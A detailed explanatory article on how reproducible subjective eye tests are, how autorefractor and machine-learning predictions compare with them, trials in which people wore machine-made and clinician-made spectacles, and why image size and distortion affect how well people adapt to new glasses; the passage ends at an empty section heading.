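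Both figures give the spread of single tests around the average for an eye, whereas Bland and Altman's limits describe differences between two measurements. *Standardised Patient Methodology to Assess Refractive Error Reproducibility* (Shah, Edgar and colleagues, 2009) explains the distinction. MacKenzie's ±0.55 D is 1.96 standard deviations of a single test, so the standard deviation is 0.28 D. When two optometrists test the same eye, both tests contribute error, so the spread of the differences between their results is √2 times as large. Their results could differ by up to 0.78 D in 95% of cases, or about three prescription steps.

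Rosenfield and Chiu's standard deviation was 0.15 D, so two tests by their examiner could differ by up to 0.41 D. A single examiner's results may vary more than this. In *Steps towards Smarter Solutions in Optometry and Ophthalmology*, an examiner tested people with a trial frame, a manual phoropter (the lens-changing instrument that sits in front of the eyes) and a digital phoropter. The limits for differences between the results from any two of these ranged from ±0.56 D to ±0.65 D, although the change of equipment may have added some variation.

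Bullimore, Fusaro and Adams (1998), in *The repeatability of automated and clinician refraction*, used more patients and stricter conditions. Two clinicians each tested 86 people aged 11 to 60 without knowing the machine's readings, the old prescription or each other's results. The limits for the difference between them were −0.90 to +0.65 D. These limits already describe differences, so dividing by √2 gives the standard deviation of a single test, which is again 0.28 D. (Shah and her co-authors multiply these limits by √2 and get 1.10 D, which counts the second test twice.)

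The autorefractor in the same study was about twice as repeatable, with limits of −0.36 to +0.40 D between two sets of five averaged readings. That makes it better for tracking changes in an eye, though not necessarily more accurate.

Shah and colleagues studied ordinary practice by sending trained patients to 102 English optometrists, who had agreed to take part but did not know when the patients would come. Shah, an optometrist, posed as a 20-year-old student with headaches. Two actors played a 44-year-old who had trouble reading and a 59-year-old who saw flashes of light. Across the three patients' six eyes, the standard deviation of M for distance vision ranged from 0.15 to 0.27 D, so two optometrists could differ by 0.42 to 0.75 D for the same eye.

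Skipped steps may explain part of this variation. Only half of the optometrists balanced the student's two eyes, and 25 did not ask the 44-year-old to compare lenses for astigmatism. The figures also come from issued prescriptions, which some optometrists had probably adjusted after the test. But the optometrists could see the patients' existing glasses, which were close to the right prescription and may have made their results more similar. Only 27% of the optometrists the team contacted took part, and they may have been more confident than the rest.

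Prescriptions vary more for eyes that are difficult to refract. Mathebula and Rubin (2022), in *Interexaminer reproducibility for subjective refractions for an ametropic participant*, sent one woman to 50 South African optometrists. Her right eye was very short-sighted and had about 4.50 D of astigmatism. They estimate that two optometrists' prescriptions for that eye could differ by up to 1.71 D, or just under 1 D without the outlying results. Possible causes include different endpoints, misunderstood instructions, squinting, and some optometrists' failure to relax her accommodation.

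A shared protocol seems to reduce the variation. Langenbucher, Wendelstein and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Manifest Subjective Refraction in a Population Screened for Refractive Surgery*, analysed 175 short-sighted eyes that three optometrists had tested on three different days in the same room. Single results had a standard deviation of 0.17 D around each eye's average. This slightly understates the error because each average includes the result being compared with it, and multiplying by √(3/2) to correct for this gives 0.21 D.

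Physician's Weekly summarises a similar comparison of 1,000 eyes over two visits. Whether the same optometrist or a different one did the second test made no clinically meaningful difference. Consistent procedure may therefore remove much of the disagreement between examiners. However, the examiners in the 175-eye study could see the machine readings and old prescriptions, which could have made their results more alike even without a common protocol.

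### The noise ceiling

Variation in the eye test limits how well any machine can appear to perform. If a perfect machine always gave the average of what many examiners would find for an eye, any difference between its result and a single eye test would be the eye test's error. If that error had a standard deviation of 0.28 D, the limits of agreement would be ±1.96 × 0.28, or ±0.55 D.

Someone who mistook MacKenzie's ±0.55 D for a limit on differences between tests would divide by √2, get a standard deviation of 0.20 D per test, and expect ±0.39 D from a perfect machine. No independent machine could achieve ±0.39 D under MacKenzie's conditions. The table gives the ceiling that each study implies.

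| Study | Tests compared | Standard deviation of one test (D) | Two tests differ by up to (D) | Limits for a perfect machine (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfield and Chiu | One examiner, 12 people | 0.15 | 0.41 | ±0.29 |
| Langenbucher and colleagues | Three examiners per eye, one clinic | 0.21 | 0.58 | ±0.41 |
| Shah and colleagues | About 100 optometrists, three patients | 0.15 to 0.27 | 0.42 to 0.75 | ±0.29 to ±0.53 |
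| MacKenzie | 40 optometrists, one patient | 0.28 | 0.78 | ±0.55 |
| Bullimore and colleagues | Two clinicians, 86 people | 0.28 | 0.78 | ±0.55 |

Which row applies depends on who does the testing. If one examiner tests everyone in a study, a personal habit such as stopping a step early shifts all the results alike. That shift appears as bias, and the limits reflect only the examiner's inconsistency from test to test. Researchers can also lower the ceiling by averaging repeated tests. If each test has a standard deviation of 0.21 D, the average of three independent tests has a standard deviation of 0.12 D, which would bring the limits for a perfect machine down to ±0.24 D.

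Most real machines agree with the eye test much less closely than these ceilings allow. Durr and colleagues found limits of about ±1.39 D, and an eye-test error of 0.28 D would account for only about a sixth of the variance behind them. Otero and colleagues found limits of ±0.77 D between an autorefractor and a clinician, and ±0.56 D between their automated eye test and the clinician. Domínguez-Vicent and colleagues found limits of about ±0.50 D between the Eye Refract and the eye test, which leave much less room for improvement. If a machine's limits were far narrower than the ceiling, the machine and the eye test would probably share some of their errors.

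### Models that predict the eye test

Machine learning can correct an autorefractor's typical errors without asking the patient anything. In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Prediction of Subjective Refraction and Clinical Determinants of Prediction Error*, Candan, Saglam and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,856 eyes from a Turkish hospital to predict the result of the eye test from the autorefractor reading, the curvature of the cornea, age and sex. The model adds together many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

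On the independent test set, 214 eyes from patients the hospital saw later, the mean error was 0.157 D for sphere and 0.152 D for cylinder. These figures are a better guide to performance on new patients than those in the abstract, which are 0.126 D for sphere and 0.137 D for cylinder. The abstract implies that its figures come from an independent test set, but the same figures appear in a table of results on the training data.

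The average error of 0.157 D is well under one prescription step, but some errors were larger. Candan and colleagues checked the predictions for 107 right eyes from the test set against two tolerances. Predictions for 17 eyes (16%) were off by more than 0.50 D in sphere or cylinder, or by more than 10° in axis. With limits of 0.25 D and 5°, 45 eyes (42%) failed. Some of the axis failures would hardly matter to the wearer, because the cylinder was weak.

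Even so, the average error is lower than the noise ceiling might suggest. Normally distributed errors average about 0.80 standard deviations in size, so if eye tests had a standard deviation of 0.28 D, even the best possible prediction of a single test would miss by 0.22 D on average. The hospital's tests may have been more consistent than that, since two experienced ophthalmologists did all of them and the study admitted only eyes that could reach 6/6. If the standard deviation were 0.15 D, as Rosenfield and Chiu found, the expected error would be 0.12 D and the model could still improve.

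The machine's reading may also have biased the eye test. The same two ophthalmologists took both measurements. They began each eye test from the autorefraction, which the model later received as an input. If an examiner tends to stop near the starting lens, some of the machine's error passes into the eye-test result, which then serves as the correct answer.

Suppose the machine measures an eye as 0.50 D more short-sighted than it really is. An examiner who started from a different lens would on average find the right one, and so disagree with the machine by 0.50 D. An examiner who started from the machine's lens and moved only halfway to the right one would disagree with it by 0.25 D. The machine would then look twice as accurate for this eye only because the examiner's result was less accurate.

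Starting the eye test from the machine's reading can make the limits of agreement much narrower. If the machine's errors have a standard deviation of 0.40 D and the eye test's own errors 0.21 D, independent measurements would have limits of ±1.96 × √(0.40² + 0.21²), or ±0.89 D. If half of the machine's error remains in the eye test result, the limits shrink to ±1.96 × √(0.20² + 0.21²), or ±0.57 D. A model trained on such results learns to keep the remaining error, and testing it on new patients doesn't reveal that error if their eye tests also started from the machine's reading.

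How much this affected the Turkish results is unknown. The ophthalmologists fogged the eyes, applied the maximum-plus rule and used a duochrome test, all of which should reduce the influence of the starting lens. In the training data, the average cylinder fell from 0.94 D by machine to 0.70 D in the eye test, so they did not simply copy the reading. But the halfway result from the test without fogging suggests that the starting lens can have a strong influence when examiners leave out a safeguard. Researchers could measure this influence directly by starting some tests from a lens set 0.50 D off the machine reading and seeing how much of the shift remained at the end.

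The same concern applies to other comparisons. Salah-Mabed and colleagues started their expert's and their algorithm's tests from the same autorefraction. Their limits of about ±0.55 D are narrower than the ±0.78 D that MacKenzie's figures imply for two independent examiners, and the shared starting lens may be part of the reason. Ohlendorf's team hid the machine's numbers from the examiner by covering part of the tablet screen with black paper. This prevents deliberate copying, but the machine's lens is still in front of the patient.

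Even a model trained on independent eye tests would predict only the prescription at which an examiner stops. Shah and her co-authors write that optometrists treat the eye test as the standard because it yields the lenses "most likely to be accepted by patients". The test result is therefore a proxy for acceptance. For the 26-year-old who measured about +4.00 D but had never worn glasses, a model that predicted +4.00 D would get a perfect score, but the patient would probably not tolerate those lenses. A model meant to predict acceptance would need to learn from records of which lenses people took home and whether they kept wearing them.

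## Trials in which people wore both prescriptions

In a 1996 American trial, people wore glasses made to a machine's prescription and glasses made to a clinician's, one pair after the other, and clearly preferred the clinician's. In a 2021 Indian trial, the wearers split almost exactly in half. A group can split evenly even if every member strongly prefers one pair, so this result does not show that both prescriptions suited each person equally well.

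### Three weeks with each pair

For *Acceptance of auto-refractor and clinician prescriptions* (1996), Bullimore, Adams and colleagues recruited 203 people aged 17 to 57 from a campus community in Berkeley, California. They excluded contact lens wearers, optometry students, and anyone with poor acuity in either eye or a disease that affects refractive error. The team averaged five autorefractor readings for each eye, and then one of four clinicians examined the patient. Seven people turned out not to need glasses and two dropped out, which left 194.

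Each patient chose a frame and wore one prescription in it for three weeks. Staff then put the other lenses into the same frame for another three weeks, so a poor fit or an unflattering shape could not favour either prescription. The order was random, and neither the patients nor the staff who dealt with them knew which lenses were which. After each period, the patients said whether they would be happy with the glasses if they had paid $100 for them, a typical price at the time.

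| | Accepted the machine's pair | Rejected the machine's pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the clinician's pair | 115 | 42 |
| Rejected the clinician's pair | 20 | 17 |

Of the 194 patients, 157 (81%) accepted the clinician's pair and 135 (70%) accepted the machine's. The difference comes entirely from the 62 patients who accepted only one pair, of whom 42 accepted the clinician's and 20 the machine's. If the two prescriptions had been equally acceptable, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance in fewer than one trial in a hundred.

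If all of these patients could have tried both pairs and kept either, only 17 would have been left without glasses they accepted. Issuing only the clinicians' prescriptions would have left 37 without acceptable glasses, and issuing only the machine's would have left 59. More than half of the people who rejected the clinician's lenses accepted the machine's.

When the patients chose a pair to keep, 99 preferred the clinician's, 54 preferred the machine's, and 41 found them equally acceptable. At least 74 of the 115 people who accepted both pairs must therefore have preferred one. The patients also rated quality of vision higher with the clinician's lenses and had less difficulty adapting to them. Acuity and wearing time did not differ significantly between the pairs.

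*‘Ease of adaptation’ predicts preferred spectacle prescriptions better than visual acuity* (2024), a reanalysis of the trial, reports that clinicians could adjust their results as they would in ordinary practice, and that an algorithm had softened some of the machine's prescriptions to make them easier to get used to. The trial therefore did not compare raw machine readings with raw eye tests, and unsoftened readings might have done worse. The lens manufacturer Hoya helped to fund the original work.

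Strang, Gray and colleagues published another study of patients' tolerance of autorefractor prescriptions in 1998. Durr and colleagues list it among earlier studies in which the eye test had a larger advantage than in their own trial.

### A portable autorefractor in India

In Durr's trial, a refractionist (an eye-care worker trained to measure prescriptions) who had taken neither measurement showed participants the two sets of trial lenses as "A" and "B". Overall, 42% preferred the eye-test lenses and 33% preferred the machine's, but the gap was much larger among older participants. Among people aged 15 to 40, 174 preferred the eye-test lenses, 168 preferred the machine's and 96 had no preference. Among those aged 41 to 70, 123 (46%) preferred the eye-test lenses, 65 (24%) preferred the machine's and 82 had no preference.

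The two prescriptions differed by 0.48 D in average power across the whole sample, and this difference barely changed with age. But the older group lost two letters of acuity with the machine's lenses compared with the eye-test lenses, while the younger group lost only half a letter. Loss of accommodation may explain this, because older people can no longer compensate for a lens that is too negative.

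The older eyes were also harder to measure. Nearly a third of the older group had at least one early cataract, compared with about 1% of the younger group. Pupils also shrink with age. Cataracts and small pupils both make it harder for a wavefront sensor to get light into the eye and back out. Durr and colleagues conclude that the age difference probably has several causes.

*Investigation of the Accuracy of a Low-Cost, Portable Autorefractor* (Joseph, Varadaraj and colleagues, 2021) tested a later version of the machine, the QuickSee, with glasses that people took home. The study enrolled 400 patients aged 18 to 40 at an eye hospital in southern India. Participants wore two pairs for a week each, in random order, one made to the machine's prescription and the other to the prescription from an eye test. Neither they nor the independent optician who made up the glasses knew which was which.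 Of the 301 who completed both follow-up visits, 152 preferred the eye-test pair and 149 the machine's.

Joseph and colleagues report a mean difference of −0.07 D between the two methods, with limits of agreement from −0.68 to +0.83 D. These figures probably contain an error, because the mean should lie midway between the limits, and their midpoint is about +0.07 D. The most likely explanation is a sign error, either in the mean or in both limits. Either way, the limits would span 1.51 D and the bias would be well under one prescription step.

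The machine's maker, PlenOptika, took part in both Indian trials. Four of the 2019 paper's authors, including Durr, who analysed the data, were inventors on patents for the machine and had a financial interest in the company. Three of them, Dave, Lage and Lim, also co-wrote the 2021 paper. PlenOptika's announcement of that trial, *QuickSee handheld autorefractor can dramatically increase access to accurate eyeglass prescriptions* (2021), names the three as its chief executive, chief technology officer and chief operating officer. It states that PlenOptika helped to design the trial but that the execution, analysis and reporting were independent of the company, which is hard to reconcile with three of its executives having co-written the paper. The participants did not know which pair was which, so the company's involvement could hardly have swayed their choices, but it could have influenced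 whom the trial enrolled and which results the paper emphasised.

The announcement also describes patients as having accepted the two kinds of glasses equally, but the published result is about preference, not acceptance.

A later trial, NCT06883032, included older people. It took place at the New England College of Optometry in Boston, with a planned 92 participants aged 18 to 65 who were to wear each pair for a week. It had an industry sponsor, and its principal investigator was a chief executive and co-founder. The registry lists the trial as completed but gave no results as of its last update in August 2025. It also dates the first enrolment to 16 February 2025 and the last visit to 28 February. Nobody could have worn two pairs for a week each in that time, so at least one date must be wrong. With 92 people, the margin of error on a preference would be about ten percentage points either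 way, and wider for the over-40s alone.

### Why the gap narrowed

The last column of the table leaves out people who had no preference.

| Trial | People | Time with each pair | Preferred eye test | Preferred machine | Eye test's share of stated preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullimore and colleagues | 194 | Three weeks | 99 | 54 | 65% |
| Durr and colleagues, aged 15 to 40 | 438 | Brief comparison | 174 | 168 | 51% |
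| Durr and colleagues, aged 41 to 70 | 270 | Brief comparison | 123 | 65 | 65% |
| Joseph and colleagues, aged 18 to 40 | 301 | One week | 152 | 149 | 50% |

Age alone doesn't seem to explain these results. The Berkeley patients favoured the clinician's lenses as strongly as the older Indian group did, although their average age was 33 and only 24 of them were 45 or over. The Indian results do suggest that age matters, since the eye test had no real advantage in either of the young groups.

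A small Spanish study also counts against age as the main cause. In *Evaluation of patient visual comfort and repeatability of refractive values*, Segura, Sanchez-Cano and colleagues (2015) had 42 people aged 18 to 35 look at a chart with one eye through three trial frames, for ten seconds each. The lenses came from an eye test, an open-view autorefractor and an aberrometer. The eye-test lens was the first choice for 26 people (62%), the aberrometer lens for 10 and the autorefractor lens for 8. These add up to 44, so the counts include either ties or a mistake. The average strength of the three prescriptions hardly differed, and more than 90% of the differences between methods were within half a dioptre.

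The evidence that better machines have narrowed the gap is mixed. The limits of agreement with the eye test were 2.77 D wide in the 2019 trial and 1.51 D wide in the 2021 trial, but the preferences of people up to 40 were evenly divided both times. Closer agreement therefore did not visibly increase preference for the machine's prescriptions. Newer devices also do not always agree more closely with the eye test. *Clinical Evaluation of an Affordable Handheld Wavefront Autorefractor in an Adult Population* compared another PlenOptika model, the QuickSee Free, with a clinical eye test in 100 Brazilian adults. The device's readings were on average 1.15 D more negative than the eye test's. The difference was still 0.83 D with eye drops to relax the focusing muscle, so accommodation was probably not the main cause.

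The eye tests in India may also have been less careful. Durr and colleagues point out that their refractionists specialised in high-volume work and had less training than the optometrists and ophthalmologists in earlier studies. In Berkeley, the clinicians could put the lenses in a trial frame and modify the prescription before settling on it. A less careful eye test would narrow the gap just as a better machine would, and we cannot tell the two apart from the preference figures alone. Durr and colleagues also suggest that Indian patients might differ in what they prefer to see or in how they respond to the examiner's instructions.

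Wearing the glasses for one week rather than three could have affected the results in either direction. A shorter trial might miss problems that emerge only after longer use, but it might also exaggerate a difference that would later fade, because the discomfort of adapting is likely to be greatest in the first days.

A quarter of the participants in the 2021 trial did not complete it. They may have been less happy with the machine's lenses than those who did, so their absence could hide a modest preference for the eye-test pair. If the 99 missing people had preferred that pair by two to one, the totals for all 400 would have been 218 to 182 in its favor, or 55% to 45%.

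Dropouts are very unlikely to have hidden a gap as large as Berkeley's in the Indian trial. All 301 people in its 2021 results chose a pair, whereas 41 of the Berkeley patients had no preference. If those 41 had been made to choose and had split evenly, about 62% of the Berkeley patients would have preferred the clinicians' lenses. For the Indian trial to reach 62%, about 94 of the 99 people missing from its results would have had to prefer the eye-test pair.

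The most plausible remaining causes are the quality of the machine and of the eye test. Researchers could separate them by having the same patients compare one machine's lenses with a refractionist's and an optometrist's.

### Errors that people notice

Experiments with deliberate prescription errors suggest that many people can detect differences as large as those between the two pairs tested in India. The wearers there might still have split evenly because they could not tell the pairs apart.

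Miller, Kris and Griffiths (1997) gave people lenses that differed from their eye-test result by small, known amounts. According to *‘Ease of adaptation’ predicts preferred spectacle prescriptions better than visual acuity*, participants noticed and disliked errors as small as +0.25 D, although such errors did not significantly change their acuity.

Atchison and colleagues (2001), in *The effect of under and over refractive correction on visual performance*, followed this up with larger errors in both directions. Fifteen young adults wore glasses that were 0.50 D too positive or too negative in one eye or both. They wore each pair for two days and compared it with a reference pair that had no added error. They generally judged the reference pair better, and a considerable proportion of them found pairs with errors unacceptable.

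Errors of 0.50 D affected acuity with both eyes open, but none of the clinical measurements, which included acuity, pupil size and depth perception, was significantly related to whether a person accepted the lenses. Atchison and colleagues tested only 15 people, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. They also found that participants used different criteria to judge the glasses.

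Rounding an ordinary prescription to the nearest 0.25 D leaves an error of at most 0.125 D in the sphere, but even that may matter slightly. AJMC's *Average Acuity-Based Outcomes Improved With Eyeglasses Using 0.05D Steps* (2023) reports a trial by Jia and colleagues in which 51 short-sighted adults wore one pair made in 0.25 D steps and one in 0.05 D steps, for a week each and in identical frames. More of them preferred the 0.05 D pair, and their average acuity was better with it. However, they rated the visual quality of the two pairs almost the same, so the preference was probably mild.

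### What an even split conceals

Suppose 100 people each try a machine-made pair and an eye-test pair, and 50 choose each. All 100 may have found the two pairs equally good and chosen at random, in which case a clinic could stop doing eye tests without making anyone's glasses worse. Or 50 people might see comfortably only through the machine's lenses and the other 50 only through the eye test's. Half of the patients would then get the wrong glasses whichever method the clinic used for everyone.

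The 2021 trial was probably between these extremes. Its limits of agreement were 1.51 D wide, so the differences between the two prescriptions had a standard deviation of about 0.39 D. If the differences were normally distributed, the two pairs of lenses differed in average power by more than 0.25 D for about half of the participants and by more than 0.50 D for a fifth. Miller's results suggest that many of these people could tell their two pairs apart.

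An even split would make sense if the machine and the examiner made errors of similar size on different people. Suppose each person has one best average power, and the eye test misses it with a standard deviation of 0.28 D, the figure from the studies of examiners' repeatability. If the machine's errors are independent of the examiner's, their standard deviation would be √(0.39² − 0.28²), or about 0.27 D. Each method would then come closer to the best lens for roughly half of the people.

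If this is right, the machine is about as good as a single eye test, but the average of the two prescriptions would be better than either. Its error relative to the best lens would have a standard deviation of about 0.19 D. Researchers could test this by making a third pair of glasses with the average prescription, which wearers should prefer to either of the others.

The same reasoning fails for the 2019 trial. Its wider limits of agreement imply a standard deviation of about 0.65 D for the machine's errors. If people always preferred the lens closer to their best one, about 74% of those with a preference should have chosen the eye test's lens. Only 51% of the younger group and 65% of the older group did, so closeness to a single best lens was at most part of what people were judging. Accommodation may have hidden some errors from the younger people, and a brief look at a chart may not reveal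 an error that would be annoying outdoors.

People's answers are also inconsistent. Someone who wore two identical pairs for three weeks each might accept one and reject the other because of a headache, a busy month at work or their mood. None of these trials included a control group that wore identical pairs, so nobody knows how often this happens.

This uncertainty affects how to interpret the results for the 62 Berkeley patients who accepted only one pair. If all of them were responding to the lenses, 20 people needed the machine's prescription. But it is also possible that none did. Random inconsistency would produce about as many people who accepted only the machine's pair as people who accepted only the clinician's, so it could account for all 20 who accepted only the machine's pair and about 20 of the 42 who accepted only the clinician's. That would leave about 22 people for whom the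 prescription made the difference, so the true number could be anywhere from about 22 to 62 of the 194 patients. Having each patient wear both pairs again, still without knowing which was which, would narrow this range, because people who needed one prescription would usually accept the same lenses again.

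## Why sharper lenses are not always the preferred ones

Most people in the Berkeley trial preferred one pair of glasses, although average acuity was about the same with both. Part of the reason may be that a new lens also changes how large things look, what shape they appear to be, and how they seem to move when the wearer turns her head. The size of these changes depends on her old glasses, which an autorefractor does not take into account.

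### Size, movement and shape

A minus lens shrinks the image on the retina and a plus lens enlarges it. For a thin lens of power F dioptres, worn d metres in front of the eye, the magnification is 1/(1 − dF). At 10 mm, a −4.00 D lens has a magnification of 1/1.04, or 0.96, so everything looks about 4% smaller. For someone who already wears glasses, the change from the old lenses matters more than the total. Going from −2.50 to −3.00 D shrinks the image by a further 0.5%.

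A change in image size also upsets the link between head and eye movements. When the head turns, a reflex turns the eyes the other way at the same speed, which keeps the image still on the retina. If a new lens shrinks the image by 4%, the eyes need to turn 4% less. Until the reflex adjusts, a 10° head turn makes the eyes overshoot by about 0.4°, and the world seems to slide. Vision scientists call this false movement "swim".

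McLean, Erkelens and colleagues (2023) isolated these effects in *The contribution of image minification to discomfort experienced in wearable optics*, using lenses that shrink the image but have no focusing power. Forty young adults who rarely or never wore glasses put them on, carried objects from a basket to marked places around a room, and said whether they would wear the lenses for about five hours a day. Thirty-five said yes to control lenses that left the image unchanged, 25 to lenses that shrank both eyes' images by 2%, and 5 to lenses that shrank them by 4%. When the lenses shrank only one eye's image, 15 said yes to the 2% version and 2 to the 4% version.

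Most symptoms were mild, with dizziness and swim the most prominent, but many people refused the lenses. They had little reason to put up with the symptoms, since the lenses did not make anything clearer. The changes in image size were also as large as those from a first pair of −2.00 or −4.00 D glasses. In the 2021 Indian trial, the two prescriptions probably differed by 0.50 D or less for about four in five people, which changes image size by half a per cent at most. Image size alone is therefore unlikely to explain many of the preferences in that trial.

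Unequal images in the two eyes cause further problems. When the wearer looks up or down, away from the lens centres, the two images shift by different amounts, and the eyes have to aim at slightly different heights. Participants reported more eyestrain when only one eye's image shrank.

Unequal images can also distort shapes. In *How small changes to one eye's retinal image*, McLean, Erkelens and Cooper (2024) asked 20 adults to hold their phones and look at them through glasses that widened the right eye's image by 3.8%. Nearly all drew the phone as a trapezoid, taller on the right.

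The effect probably occurs because the brain judges depth from differences between the two eyes' images. A surface turned to face the right eye, with its left side nearer, makes a wider image in that eye, and the magnifier widens the image in the same way. But the nearer side of a turned rectangle should also look taller, and the phone's image was still rectangular. A phone that was taller on its far, right-hand side would fit both clues. Familiarity did not weaken the effect, which was about as strong for the phone as for a plastic square that participants had never seen.

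Only half of the participants saw the phone as slanted, although the slant signal probably caused the distortion. Wearers may similarly notice that something is wrong without being able to say what it is. Hannaford (2026) warns in *Distortion management strategies and applications in practice* that patients often describe blur, tilt or instability as distortion.

McLean, Manning and Cooper (2022), in *Perceptual Adaptation to Continuous Versus Intermittent Exposure to Spatial Distortions*, give a formula for the slant that the two images imply. If one eye's image is M times as wide as the other's, the surface is z centimetres away and the pupils are a centimetres apart, then:

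tan(slant) = (M − 1)/(M + 1) × 2z/a

The calculated slant is 9.8° for a 3.8% magnifier, a screen 29.3 cm away and pupils 6.3 cm apart. Participants saw a slant of 8° to 9° when they could use only the differences between the two eyes' images. A 1.00 D cylinder in one lens can widen or narrow that eye's image by about 1%, which by the same formula would make a page 40 cm away appear turned by 3.6°.

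A difference in sphere between the two eyes should cause less apparent slant. Making one eye's image taller creates the opposite slant to making it wider, so enlarging it equally in all directions cancels much of the slant. A cylinder changes the image more in one direction than the other, so the two effects do not cancel.

### Why oblique cylinders are troublesome

A cylinder set at 90° or 180° can make a square look like a rectangle, but upright lines stay upright. An oblique cylinder stretches or squeezes the image along a diagonal, so upright lines lean. Elliott, Black and Wood (2020), in *Subjective Verticality Is Disrupted by Astigmatic Visual Distortion in Older People*, give the lean in degrees as −0.29 f sin 2θ, where f is the percentage difference in magnification between the cylinder's two directions and θ is its axis. The lean is greatest when the axis is at 45°.

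The angle term is the same as in J45, the oblique component of astigmatism. For a lens 10 mm from the eye, the lean is about 0.58° for each dioptre of J45. The short-sighted patient from the first section has a J45 of 0.22 D in her old glasses and 0.59 D in the machine reading, so the machine's lens would tilt upright lines by a further 0.2°. Even a tilt this small can matter because many people have cylinders whose axes mirror each other in the two eyes. Upright lines then lean in opposite directions, and the brain can interpret the mismatch as a wall leaning towards the wearer or a sloping floor.

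Elliott and his co-authors asked 12 young and 12 older adults to set a rod upright while dots rotated around it. In the young group, the average error rose from 1.2° without an added lens to 2.1° with an oblique magnifier, about what the formula predicts. In the older group it rose from 3.4° to 5.6°, more than twice the predicted change. Blur was probably not responsible, because ordinary astigmatic lenses reduced acuity by about four lines and the magnifiers by less than one, yet the magnifiers disturbed the older group's settings more.

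Elliott and colleagues suggest that older people rely more on vision to judge what is upright because the balance organs in the inner ear decline with age. But the older group's error also reached 5.6° with a horizontal magnifier, which should not tilt upright lines. This may be because the magnifier interacted with the optical flaws of the participants' own eyes. If so, a change in cylinder at any angle could unsettle an older wearer.

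### How people get used to new lenses

How long people take to adapt to new glasses varies widely. For *What are patients’ beliefs about, and experiences of, adaptation to glasses*, Hughes, Fylan and Elliott (2021) held group discussions with 22 people who had struggled with at least one pair. One woman loved her progressive lenses, which combine distance and reading powers, within a day. Another person's headaches from new glasses settled after a couple of weeks. A third paid about £250 for progressive lenses, felt dizzy when she put them on at home, and never wore them again.

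*Parallel Adaptation to Spatially Distinct Distortions* points out that progressive lenses are hard to get used to partly because their distortions run in opposite directions on the left and the right. The visual system has to adjust differently to different parts of the view.

Some adaptation happens within hours. In the 2022 study by McLean and colleagues, 30 people went about their day with a 3.8% magnifier over one eye, half for five hours straight and half in five one-hour sessions. The shape distortion shrank by about a quarter in both groups. The apparent slant fell by about 1° from 8.4° in the continuous group and by 0.7° from 8.9° in the other, though the second change could be due to chance. Results did not differ clearly between the two schedules, so the experiment does not show whether new wearers do better by keeping their glasses on all day.

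The eye reflex can also adjust quickly, although swim may return for a moment whenever the glasses go on or come off.

An accurate lens can look wrong to someone who has adapted to an uncorrected eye. *Automatic compensation enhances the orientation perception in chronic astigmatism* reports that people with long-standing astigmatism judged the orientation of lines more accurately than people with normal vision who were given artificial astigmatism. The visual systems of people with long-standing astigmatism had apparently learned to cancel some of the distortion. When a new lens corrects the astigmatism, that compensation may persist for a while and distort a correct image.

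People also adapt to blur. After even a few minutes, they see somewhat better through it, and a given image may look less blurred to them. Some people in the discussion groups said the clearer view through new glasses was uncomfortable at first, and took breaks by wearing their old pair.

Whether people wear new glasses long enough to adapt depends partly on how much they trust their optometrist. Hughes and colleagues found that people who trusted the optometrist expected early problems to pass, while those who lacked that trust looked for faults. The same lenses could therefore succeed at one practice and fail at another.

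### Ease of adaptation in the Berkeley trial

*‘Ease of adaptation’ predicts preferred spectacle prescriptions better than visual acuity* examines what the preferred glasses in the Berkeley data had in common. After three weeks with each pair, patients rated their distance vision from 0 to 10 and how easy the glasses had been to get used to, from 0 ("unable to accept") to 10 ("no trouble"). Staff also measured the patients' acuity with both eyes open.

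Among the 150 patients in the reanalysis who preferred one pair, acuity averaged −0.09 logMAR with both pairs. The median rating for distance vision was 9 with the preferred pair and 8 with the other, and the median rating for ease was 8 with the preferred pair and 5 with the other. The next table covers only people whose scores for the two pairs differed by at least the stated amount.

| Measure | Difference between the pairs | People | Preferred the better-scoring pair |
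|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of adaptation | 3 points or more | 77 | 94% |
| Ease of adaptation | 2 points or more | 111 | 89% |
| Rated distance vision | 3 points or more | 41 | 59% |
| Rated distance vision | 2 points or more | 79 | 62% |
| Acuity | 0.08 logMAR (four letters) or more | 32 | 59% |
| Acuity | 0.06 logMAR (three letters) or more | 51 | 55% |

Of the 77 people who rated one pair much easier to adapt to than the other, about 72 (94%) preferred the easier pair. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives this figure as 94% "of all participants". The other 73 people who had a preference rated the two pairs within two points of each other for ease.

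The ease rating may also partly measure preference. Its lowest score means "unable to accept", which is close to a rejection, and patients rated the second pair at the same visit where they chose between the two. Someone who disliked a pair because distant signs looked blurred might also have remembered it as hard to get used to. Ratings from the first few days, before patients had made up their minds, would be better evidence that ease of adaptation causes the preference.

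The result for acuity is weak evidence that sharpness doesn't matter. With only 32 people, the true share who prefer the sharper pair could be anywhere from 42% to 74%. Some of the four-letter differences were probably due to chance, given how much acuity scores vary when people read a chart twice. The median difference between the two pairs was only two letters. The data suggest that small differences in acuity rarely decide which pair people prefer, but not that people would accept glasses that made them read two fewer lines on the chart.

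The published results for rated vision contradict each other. The paper reports a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences between the two pairs by size and checks how consistently they favour the preferred pair. The test statistic was −7.80 for rated vision, almost as strong as the −8.32 for ease. But if only about 60% of the people with large differences preferred the pair they rated higher, the statistic could be no stronger than about −5, even if everyone with a smaller difference preferred the higher-rated pair. If the percentages are wrong, rated vision may predict preference nearly as well as ease does.

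In a later trial, reported in *Assessment of Visual Quality Improvement as a Result of Spectacle Personalization* (Benyó, István and colleagues, 2023), 60 people wore two similar-looking pairs of glasses for two weeks each, one in a standard frame and one in a frame built from a scan of the wearer's face. Thirty-seven chose to keep the personalised pair, and their preferences depended mainly on perceived visual quality, with comfort second. Two of the authors worked for Hoya, which makes the personalised frames. A split at least as uneven as 37 to 23 would also arise by chance about one time in eleven.

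The Berkeley reanalysis also used a statistical model to predict, from ease, rated vision and acuity, which patients would have been happy to pay for the clinician's pair. The model classified 80% of the 195 patients correctly, but 158 of them said yes, so guessing "yes" every time would have been right for 81%. Still, higher ratings for ease and vision went with a greater chance of a yes, while better acuity did not.

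Adding the size of the change from the old glasses did not improve the model. This does not rule out the idea that optical changes make new glasses unpleasant, because the model already included the ease rating. If a big change makes glasses hard to get used to, and that difficulty makes people unhappy, then the size of the change adds little once the ease rating is known. A better test would be whether bigger changes lead to lower ease ratings, which the paper does not report.

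### What a 20-minute trial can forecast

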